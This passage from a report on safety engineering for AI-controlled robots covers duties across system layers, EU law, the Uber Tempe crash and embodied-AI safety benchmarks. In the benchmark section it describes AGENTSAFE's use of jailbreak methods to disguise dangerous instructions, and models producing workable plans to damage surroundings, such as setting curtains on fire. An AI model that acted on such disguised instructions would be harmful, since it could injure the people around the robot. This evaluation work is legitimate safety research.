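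| Topics (L2–L3) | The model developer states the model's delays and known failures. The integrator adds a guard. | Error rates for each kind of scene, and tests of the guard | The developer has tested the model only on other robots |
| Network (L3–L4) | The cloud provider keeps the service running and controls access. The integrator makes the robot safe without it. | Outage records, and a trial with the network switched off | The provider offers a refund for an outage, which does not help a robot stuck in an elevator |
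| Updates (L4 to any layer) | The model developer announces each change. The integrator reassesses the robot before release. | A list of changes, with the tests repeated for each | A remote model changes without notice |
| People and robot | The integrator states what staff must do. The operator trains them and reports near misses. | Training records and an incident log | The design relies on staff who don't know about it |

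The integrator has a duty at almost every boundary because it is usually the only party that can see all the assumptions. Someone at that company has to keep a list of these assumptions and record who is responsible for each.

### Disclaimers and updates

Suppose the supplier's terms of use for the robot's language model exclude any purpose for which an error could injure someone. The supplier then guarantees nothing about safety. The integrator can still use the model to interpret a nurse's request, provided that the drawer lock, the speed filter and the other guards stop a wrong interpretation from causing harm. If the robot's safety depends on the model's answer, the integrator has to produce the missing safety evidence itself or choose another model.

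An update can invalidate evidence that was good when the integrator collected it. Under contract theory, a replacement part may assume less than the old one and guarantee more, but not the reverse. Suppose a new detector misses half as many people but takes 0.08 seconds longer. Developers who looked only at its accuracy would release it. But the robot's reaction time rises from 0.3 to 0.38 seconds, so at 1 metre per second it travels 8 centimetres further before stopping. If someone is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the robot needs 21 centimetres more separation in total.

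The new detector may still make the robot safer overall, but the old assessment no longer shows that the robot can stop in time. The integrator has to lower the speed, make another program faster or repeat the assessment with the new delay. It doesn't have to repeat the drawer lock tests, because the lock doesn't depend on the detector.

### What the standards ask for

Standards already allocate these duties. Feng and colleagues match the standards to layers by the kind of danger each one addresses. Sorting them by what they require, and of whom, gives a slightly different result.

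| Standard | What it asks for | Mainly addressed to | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | A reliability target for each safety function, and control of random failures and design errors throughout its life | Designers of safety functions and their parts | Mostly L1 and L2 |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Safe industrial robots (part 1) and safe installations (part 2) | Robot makers (part 1) and integrators (part 2) | L1, L2 and the control part of L3 |
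| ISO 21448 | A search for hazards that arise although nothing is broken, including foreseeable misuse | Carmakers and their suppliers | Mostly L1 sensors and L3 |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole autonomous product, kept up to date after release | Whoever claims that the product is safe | All four |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | No requirements, only guidance on AI in and around safety functions | Designers who use AI there | Mostly L3 |

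ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI components by how they affect a safety function and by how far existing methods can verify them. A small model that engineers can check with ordinary methods needs little extra, but a model they can check only partly needs compensating measures, such as a guard. Since a technical report can't impose requirements, the standards committees have been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements.

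None of these standards fully fits the hospital robot. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 21448 covers road vehicles. ISO 13482, for personal care robots, is closer but barely addresses models delivered from a cloud server. IEC 62443 can fill part of the security gap. Standards are generally voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires them.

In Control Engineering's *How to create a physical AI security, safety framework*, an engineer calls IEC 61508 an excellent starting point but wants "adaptive" safety measures instead of fixed responses, because cutting the power may not make a robot safe. The engineer is right about power, as the falling humanoid showed, but an adaptive measure is harder to guarantee. Its supplier would have to state how far it may adapt and show that the robot is safe throughout that range.

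### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For the hospital robot, the main claim might be that it will not injure people in this hospital's corridors. That claim could rest on three others: the robot detects people, it stops in time, and any contact that still occurs is gentle. Each needs evidence, such as detection tests for the first, braking measurements for the second and force measurements for the third.

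The argument also records what each piece of evidence depends on. If the braking tests took place on dry vinyl, the claim about stopping applies only to dry vinyl. When the maker changes the detector, it can trace the detector through the argument to find the claims that need new evidence. Under UL 4600, the maker should also keep checking claims after release, for example by comparing the predicted number of people the detector misses with the fleet's records.

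However, readers of a tidy argument can miss how much doubt has accumulated. If each of the three supporting claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 15%. People who write a safety case for their own product may also collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work on it. A reviewer from outside the project should therefore try to prove the main claim false.

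### European law in December 2026

European Union (EU) law assigns duties by a party's role in the market rather than by layer. Four laws matter most for a robot like the one in the hospital.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main demand | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | Makers, importers and distributors, and anyone who substantially modifies a machine | A risk assessment and safe control systems | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
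| Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) | Makers, importers and distributors of products with digital elements | Secure design, security updates and reports of attacks | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act (2024/1689, as amended) | Mainly providers and users of AI systems | Transparency, and stricter duties for high-risk systems | Transparency since 2 August 2026, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
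| Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Makers of products and components, including software, and in some cases importers and sellers | Compensation for harm caused by a defect | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

**Machinery.** The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until 20 January. After that, a new regulation requires makers to protect safety functions against accidental or deliberate corruption. If a safety component's behaviour evolves through machine learning, an independent body must assess it. It is less clear whether this covers a person detector that stops learning before delivery. Anyone who changes a machine in a way its maker did not plan, and creates a danger that calls for new protective measures, takes on the maker's duties. A hospital that installed another company's driving model could take on those duties.

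**AI.** The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation in July. According to the French occupational-risk organization Eurogip, the regulation moved machinery to another section of the AI Act's annex. In principle, a machine's maker therefore does not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act, and the technical requirements for AI are to come through machinery law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), writing in May, before the regulation was adopted, expected that makers could rely on AI Act standards until machinery has its own, but would still have to assess risks by current technical standards.

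The stricter duties do apply to AI safety components in some other products, such as medical devices and lifts, starting on 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A delivery robot is probably not a medical device, but one that adjusted a patient's infusion pump might be. Systems already on the market by that date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This spares makers from reassessing every old product, but it might also tempt them to delay major safety improvements.

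Since September, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The act counts remote data processing as part of a product if the maker is responsible for it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A flaw like the one in Shark's cloud permissions could therefore fall under the maker's duties even though the vacuums worked as designed. The act excludes most cars and medical devices, which have their own rules.

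**Liability.** The directive replaces rules from 1985, which still cover older products. An injured person has to show a defect, harm and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it once the person has shown that it is likely. A maker remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control or by missing security updates. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

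A disclaimer cannot take this right away from the injured person. If a defective language model contributes to a nurse's injury, she can claim from the robot's maker and possibly from the model's supplier, whatever the contract between the two companies says. The contract affects how they later divide the cost. The directive does not make the hospital liable merely for using the robot, but the hospital may still owe compensation under national law or as the nurse's employer.

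### The United States and China

The United States has no single equivalent of these laws. Federal agencies regulate vehicles, medical devices and workplaces separately, and people injured by a product mostly sue under state law. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and the regulator can require a recall if a defect appears later. This lets companies introduce new designs quickly but delays much of the judgment about safety until after release.

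China relies more on permits and local trials. It suspended new permits for autonomous driving after the Wuhan stoppage. Under Shenzhen's 2022 rules, when a driverless car is at fault in an accident, its owner or manager pays first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect was to blame. In the EU, a victim can claim directly from the manufacturer. Under either system, the victim can sue without first working out which layer failed.

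### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not assign blame, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

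The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, while travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

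Uber had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second at that point, because false alarms could make it brake violently and unnecessarily. Uber intended the delay to give the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

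By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car would still have hit her without the one-second delay. It had about 22 metres left when it recognized the emergency, and needed to brake at about 8.4 metres per second squared to stop in time. Uber had limited its software to 7, although police tests showed that the car could manage about 9. Braking at 7 immediately would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 miles per hour, but Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to an increase of 5 metres per second squared each second. With that limit and no delay, the impact speed would have been just over 30 miles per hour. Uber later removed the delay and quadrupled the build-up limit, which by the same calculation would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 miles per hour.

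The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no rule for which system's commands the brakes should follow. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in an independent track test the car also either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly.

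The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

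The table shows what Uber relied on after it had weakened or left out each protection.

| Protection | Uber's decision | What it relied on instead |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a pedestrian's path | Made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, unless the software kept classifying them as pedestrians | Emergency response by the operator |
| Its own emergency braking | Delayed it, and ruled it out if a crash was unavoidable | The operator |
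| Volvo's emergency braking | Switched it off | Its own system and the operator |
| A second operator | Removed about five months earlier, after a tablet had simplified the note-taking | The remaining operator |
| Video checks on operators | Carried out rarely | The operator's discipline, and reports from colleagues |

Almost every row ends with the operator, who was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber had reason to doubt the safety of relying on operators, since its occasional video checks had already caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. The NTSB also cites research showing that people monitor an automated system less well when it rarely fails. Improvements to the driving software could therefore make the operator a weaker backup.

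Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Arizona did not require an application to test a self-driving car with a person inside, so no state official had reviewed Uber's plan. Federal safety reports were voluntary.

The legal outcome did not follow the NTSB's list of causes. A prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to Fortune (2019), and the company settled with Herzberg's family. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, first faced a charge of negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The law also bars NTSB reports as evidence in civil claims for damages, which keeps the investigation of causes separate from decisions about who must pay.

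### Do layers clarify responsibility?

The layers would have helped Uber's engineers describe the crash. The lost tracking history and the delayed braking belong to L3, while Volvo's braking system was a separate product with its own sensors and software. But the operator, her supervisors and the decision to remove her colleague all fall outside the four layers. An analyst who assigned an owner to each layer could therefore have missed human oversight, on which nearly all the other protections depended.

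Uber also controlled the driving system and employed the operators, so the gaps arose within one company rather than from several companies blaming one another. Uber had weakened several protections for reasons that made sense separately. For example, the NTSB accepts that briefly holding back a planned movement may be technically reasonable in an experimental system. But nobody had adequately assessed the combined effect of weakening these protections.

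Layers can make this problem worse when different companies supply them. The lidar supplier can show that its sensor met its specification, the model developer can point to a disclaimer, the cloud provider can show that it delivered the promised uptime, and all three may be right. Contracts at the interfaces reveal gaps in responsibility before an accident only if someone reads them together and has the authority to stop the robot's release.

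For the hospital robot, the integrator should be responsible for every assumption that no other party has knowingly accepted, and should check that the parties who accepted one can do what they agreed to. The integrator could not then defend itself by saying that a nurse was supposed to watch the robot, unless the hospital had agreed to this and the nurse had time to do it.

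## How can the whole stack be tested?

Suppose the maker of the hospital robot tests each layer separately before releasing an update. The brakes stop the robot within the specified distance (L1), messages arrive on time (L2), the new detector finds more people than the old one (L3), and the robot accepts only a correctly signed file (L4). But the old detector measured distances from the front bumper, and the new one measures them from the middle of the robot, 40 centimetres further back. The planner still uses the bumper as the starting point, so it overestimates the free space ahead of the robot by 40 centimetres. When it plans to stop 30 centimetres short of a bed, the robot hits the bed at about 0.45 metres per second.

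All four tests gave correct results, and none could have revealed the collision. To find it, the maker has to run the layers together and trace the distance error through them until it either disappears or affects the robot's movement. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to check whether a wrong prediction changed the plan, whether the new plan changed a command, and whether that command did any harm.

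### From written questions to real corridors

Engineers can choose among four kinds of test, which differ in how much of the real machine takes part.

| Test | What runs | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static questions | A model answers questions about a text or picture | Whether the model recognizes a described hazard | The consequences of the model's own actions |
| Closed-loop simulation | The software acts on a simulated ward, which changes in response | How errors build up over many steps, even deadly ones | Whatever the simulator does not represent |
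| Hardware-in-the-loop | The robot's real computers and motor controllers, connected to a simulated ward | Real delays, overloads and firmware faults | Real grip, light, wear and contact |
| Trials on the real machine | The whole robot, with dummies in place of people | Stopping distances and contact forces | Rare events, and those too dangerous to stage |

A simulation can show that a robot would keep driving into a bed if its velocity commands stopped arriving. A hardware-in-the-loop test can show whether the real motor controller detects the loss of commands within 200 milliseconds while the main computer is overloaded. Measuring how far the robot then slides on a mopped floor requires a physical test on that surface.

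Feng and colleagues warn that simulators commonly assume calibrated sensors, fixed delays, motors that do exactly what the software commands, and simplified contact. Suppose a simulator delays every message by 50 milliseconds, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second keeps a margin of 20 centimetres. The simulation shows no collisions. A real network with the same average delay might occasionally take 300 milliseconds. The robot would then travel 25 centimetres further than in the simulation, which is more than its margin.

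Simulations can also make a robot look safer for reasons unrelated to caution. In the HazardArena experiments, π0 completed a smaller share of the hazardous tasks in simulation than on a real arm, though differences between the two sets of trials may explain some of the gap.

### What the public benchmarks measure

*EARBench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,636 static test cases created with language models, half with a written scene and half with a generated picture. Each case includes an instruction that invites a particular danger, such as heating food in a metal bowl in the microwave. The model under test writes a plan, and another language model judges it. On average, 95.75% of the plans contained the danger, and the rate for the best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was still 93.67%. Two kinds of added safety prompt improved the results by only 4% and 14% on average.

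Every case was a trap, so these figures do not mean that 19 out of 20 ordinary plans are dangerous. Zhu and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with those of five people on 200 cases, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. Kappa was 0.48 when the judge was not told which danger to look for and 0.85 when it was. An automatic judge of this kind is therefore fairly reliable for the dangers that the test's designers thought of, and much less reliable for others.

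*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests the model in a loop with a physics simulator. At each step the model chooses one of 18 skills, such as "open" or "place on top", the simulator carries it out, and the model receives new pictures. Some dangers become visible only during the task, such as stains on a plate inside a closed cabinet. The 161 household scenarios contain 388 risks, and the benchmark checks each one just before or after the step that makes it matter. If the robot puts an apple on the stained plate and wipes the plate afterwards, it fails, even though the kitchen looks fine at the end.

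The table shows results for three of the models as percentages of tasks. The last column is the difference between the previous two columns.

| Model | Prompt | Completed | Completed safely | Completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General reminder about safety | 81.3 | 33.8 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4o | List the hazards first | 53.8 | 33.8 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General reminder about safety | 76.3 | 38.8 | 37.5 |
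| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | List the hazards first | 56.3 | 33.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General reminder about safety | 78.8 | 42.5 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | List the hazards first | 75.0 | 52.5 | 22.5 |

GPT-4o's unsafe completions fell by more than half with the hazards listed, but a ranking by safe completions would show no benefit. It is less certain that GPT-4o became safer overall, because a robot that lights a stove and then gets stuck may start a fire even though it has not completed the task.

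When Lu and colleagues gave the models the exact safety conditions, GPT-4o's safe completions doubled to 67.5%. They conclude that the models mainly fail to notice hazards and can usually avoid those they know about. Their explanation is plausible, although the conditions also contain clues about the steps to take.

Scores on another of their measures can be misleadingly high. It is the share of safety conditions that the robot met, counting only those triggered by its own actions. When given the exact conditions, Qwen2.5-VL-32B met 100% of those that apply before a risky step, but it did hardly anything that could go wrong and completed fewer than 2% of the tasks.

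IS-Bench has no people, and nothing in it moves unless the robot moves it, so it cannot test a case such as a person stepping out of a side room. Yin and colleagues add that IS-Bench leaves out openly hazardous instructions.

*AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tests five models on 1,350 dangerous instructions and 450 harmless ones, written for 45 simulated rooms. It also uses six jailbreak methods to produce 8,100 disguised versions of the dangerous instructions. It scores perception, planning and execution separately, which helps to show at which stage a dangerous instruction is stopped.

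Qwen2.5-72B, for example, produced a workable plan for 89% of the undisguised instructions to damage the surroundings, such as setting fire to the curtains, but only 17% succeeded in the simulator. With harmless instructions, it produced workable plans for 87% and completed 64%. Liu and colleagues note that a plan can fail because the simulator doesn't support an action or an object's state. The 17% may therefore reflect the simulator's limits more than the model's caution. A tester who looked only at the final result would have missed most of the dangerous plans.

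Liu and colleagues also conclude that the jailbreaks made the models refuse much less often. Their tables support this only for GLM-4V-9B. The other four models refused more of the disguised instructions than of the plain ones, in all three categories of harm. Qwen's rate of workable plans for damaging the surroundings fell from 89% to 22%, perhaps because some disguises, such as ciphers, made the instruction hard to follow. Several other figures differ between the paper's text and its tables, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

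A newer benchmark, *LABSHIELD* (2026), is closer to the work of a robot that carries medical samples. It has 164 tasks from three laboratories, each with simultaneous views from several cameras, and sorts them into four levels of complexity and four of danger. Feng and colleagues report that the safety performance of general-purpose models fell by an average of 32.0% in its high-risk scenarios. Like EARBench, it tests reasoning and planning, so a good score would not show that the robot's gripper can hold a wet flask.

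Safety benchmarks for embodied agents are still rarely set in laboratories. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that they remain concentrated in household simulators. EARBench, IS-Bench and AGENTSAFE tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages may not apply to current models.

### Which layers do they test?

Feng and colleagues sort eleven academic benchmarks by layer. They assign six to the decision layer (L3), two to middleware and decisions (L2 and L3), and three to the physical and middleware layers (L1 and L2). The five assigned partly to middleware fit that layer badly. EARBench has no simulator or message system, and IS-Bench sends each chosen skill to a simulator. LABSHIELD and SafePlan-Bench test planning. *HASARD* (2025) tests constrained learning in the video game Doom. It is a reasonable test of learning from images,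 but Doom has no motor controllers or ROS topics.

The labels seem to reflect the kind of danger in each scenario. A plan that puts a flammable liquid beside a heater creates a physical hazard, but the error is in L3. It would be more useful to classify a test by the layer in which the tester introduces the fault. By that rule, nearly all of the eleven would be classified under L3, and none shows what happens when a velocity command arrives late.

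None of the eleven is listed under all four layers. Feng and colleagues describe, as future work, a benchmark that would combine disturbed sensors, middleware failures, jailbreaks and poisoned data. AGENTSAFE comes closest to tracing a fault through successive stages, but all its faults enter through the instruction. ATEC2026, a robotics competition that the survey lists separately, comes closest to testing a whole machine because it combines simulation with real-world trials, but the survey does not describe it as injecting faults layer by layer.

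One obstacle is the number of fault combinations. Suppose the hospital robot's maker lists ten faults for each of the four layers. Testing each fault alone takes 40 runs, testing every pair of faults from different layers takes 600, and testing every combination of one fault per layer takes 10,000. If each run is a five-minute delivery, the pairs take 50 hours and the four-way combinations take almost five weeks of nonstop testing. The maker could try all the combinations in a fast simulation and repeat the worst ones on real hardware, but this would still miss any combination that is dangerous only because of something the simulator leaves out.

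### Grading the result

To compare such tests, evaluators need a common scale for what happened at the end. Feng and colleagues propose five grades:

- S1: an anomaly in data or a model, with no effect on the task or the robot's movements.
- S2: the task suffers but can recover, and the robot makes no unsafe movement.
- S3: a limited unintended movement that stays within a predefined safety envelope, that normal control or a person can stop, and that causes no injury or damage.
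- S4: a movement outside the envelope, an imminent danger that requires protective intervention, or an injury or damage that is not severe.
- S5: death, severe injury or comparably irreversible harm.

They adapted the grades from a 2026 white paper by the security company DARKNAVY, which they label as a vendor document without peer review, so the scale is a proposal, not an established standard. An event qualifies for S3 only if it meets every condition of that grade. Otherwise, it receives the highest grade whose threshold it reaches. Evaluators should report the worst result they can reproduce, and keep it separate from the worst case they think might happen.

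The same middleware fault can lead to very different grades. Suppose the message system drops all velocity commands for two seconds while the hospital robot is moving at 0.8 metres per second.

| Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|
| A watchdog stops the wheels after 0.2 seconds. The robot halts within 48 centimetres, on floor that the planner had already checked, and later resumes its delivery. | S2 |
| There is no watchdog. The robot rolls on for 1.6 metres in an empty corridor, inside its permitted area and with a working stop button. | S3 |
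| There is no watchdog, and a nurse is standing one metre ahead. The robot hits her and bruises her leg. | S4 |

If the nurse fell and broke her hip, the last outcome could be S5. The first two rows differ because of the watchdog, but the second and third differ only in the nurse's position. A maker who tests in an empty corridor will therefore get less severe grades for the same software.

The grades also depend on how the maker defines the safety envelope. If the envelope excludes any movement without a recent command, the roll through the empty corridor becomes an S4. Testers should agree on the envelope before the first run, because otherwise the maker could improve its grades by widening the envelope afterwards.

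### Timing the fault

A grade describes how a run ended but not how close the robot came to a worse outcome. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to also record how far a fault spread, where something stopped it, how long detection took, and how the robot recovered. For the dropped commands, the fault's spread is the number of interfaces it crossed. The fault stops between L2 and L1 if the motor controller rejects the outdated speed, but it has reached the physical world if the wheels keep turning.

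Time to detection runs from the start of the fault until some part of the robot recognizes it, and intervention delay runs from then until the brakes act. If the fault starts when the robot is 1.2 metres from a bed and moving at 0.8 metres per second, the robot needs 32 centimetres to brake. It travels another 8 centimetres if the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond. It covers the remaining 80 centimetres in one second, so it must detect the fault within that time.

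Average detection times can hide failures to meet this limit. Suppose a tester injects ten faults, and the robot detects eight after 0.2 seconds and never detects the other two. If the tester leaves out the missed faults, the average is 0.2 seconds, well within the limit. It would be more informative to report that the robot detected eight of the ten faults within the available second.

### How resets inflate recovery

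After a collision, the simulator resets the robot to its starting point with straight wheels and a full battery. Feng and colleagues warn that evaluators overstate recovery if they count these resets as successes or leave out lasting damage and repair costs.

Suppose a tester injects a fault into each of 100 simulated deliveries. The robot resumes its task by itself in 60, gets stuck in 30 and hits something in 10. The next delivery always starts normally, so a tester who checks only whether the robot is working again will report 100% recovery, even though the robot recovered by itself in only 60% of cases. In a hospital, staff would have to attend to the other 40 cases, which would take nearly seven hours at ten minutes each.

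Resets also prevent one failure from contributing to the next. If each real collision has a 5% chance of knocking the lidar out of line, the chance that ten collisions do so at least once is

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40.

The real robot would then make its later deliveries with a faulty sensor, whereas the simulated robot starts each delivery with a perfect one. A tester can partly correct for this by carrying damage over from one run to the next, if someone has measured how often the damage occurs on the real robot.

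### Has layered analysis itself been tested?

Because Feng and colleagues' survey only reviews existing work, it cannot show whether engineers find more hazards with the four layers than with another method. Researchers have made small comparisons of this kind for older methods. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students analyse three systems, including train doors and antilock brakes. The students identified a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA than with fault trees or FMEA, which examines the ways each component can fail. STPA also took beginners more time.

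*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to one collision-avoidance system for cars and obtained similar results. Students may use a method differently from experienced engineers, and a single system may happen to suit both methods. Neither study included a layered method, so they offer no direct evidence about the four-layer scheme.

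A comparison for the hospital robot would also face the problem that nobody knows the full list of hazards. Suppose a team using the layers finds 30 hazards, a team using STPA finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. Together they have found 36. If the two teams' finds were independent, the total number could be estimated as

30 × 24 / 18 = 40,

which would leave about four undiscovered. But both teams will probably find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, so the true number is likely to be higher. Real accidents with known causes would avoid this difficulty, but researchers would still need several teams for each method, because with only one, a lead of six hazards might be due to a single member who had once worked as a nurse.
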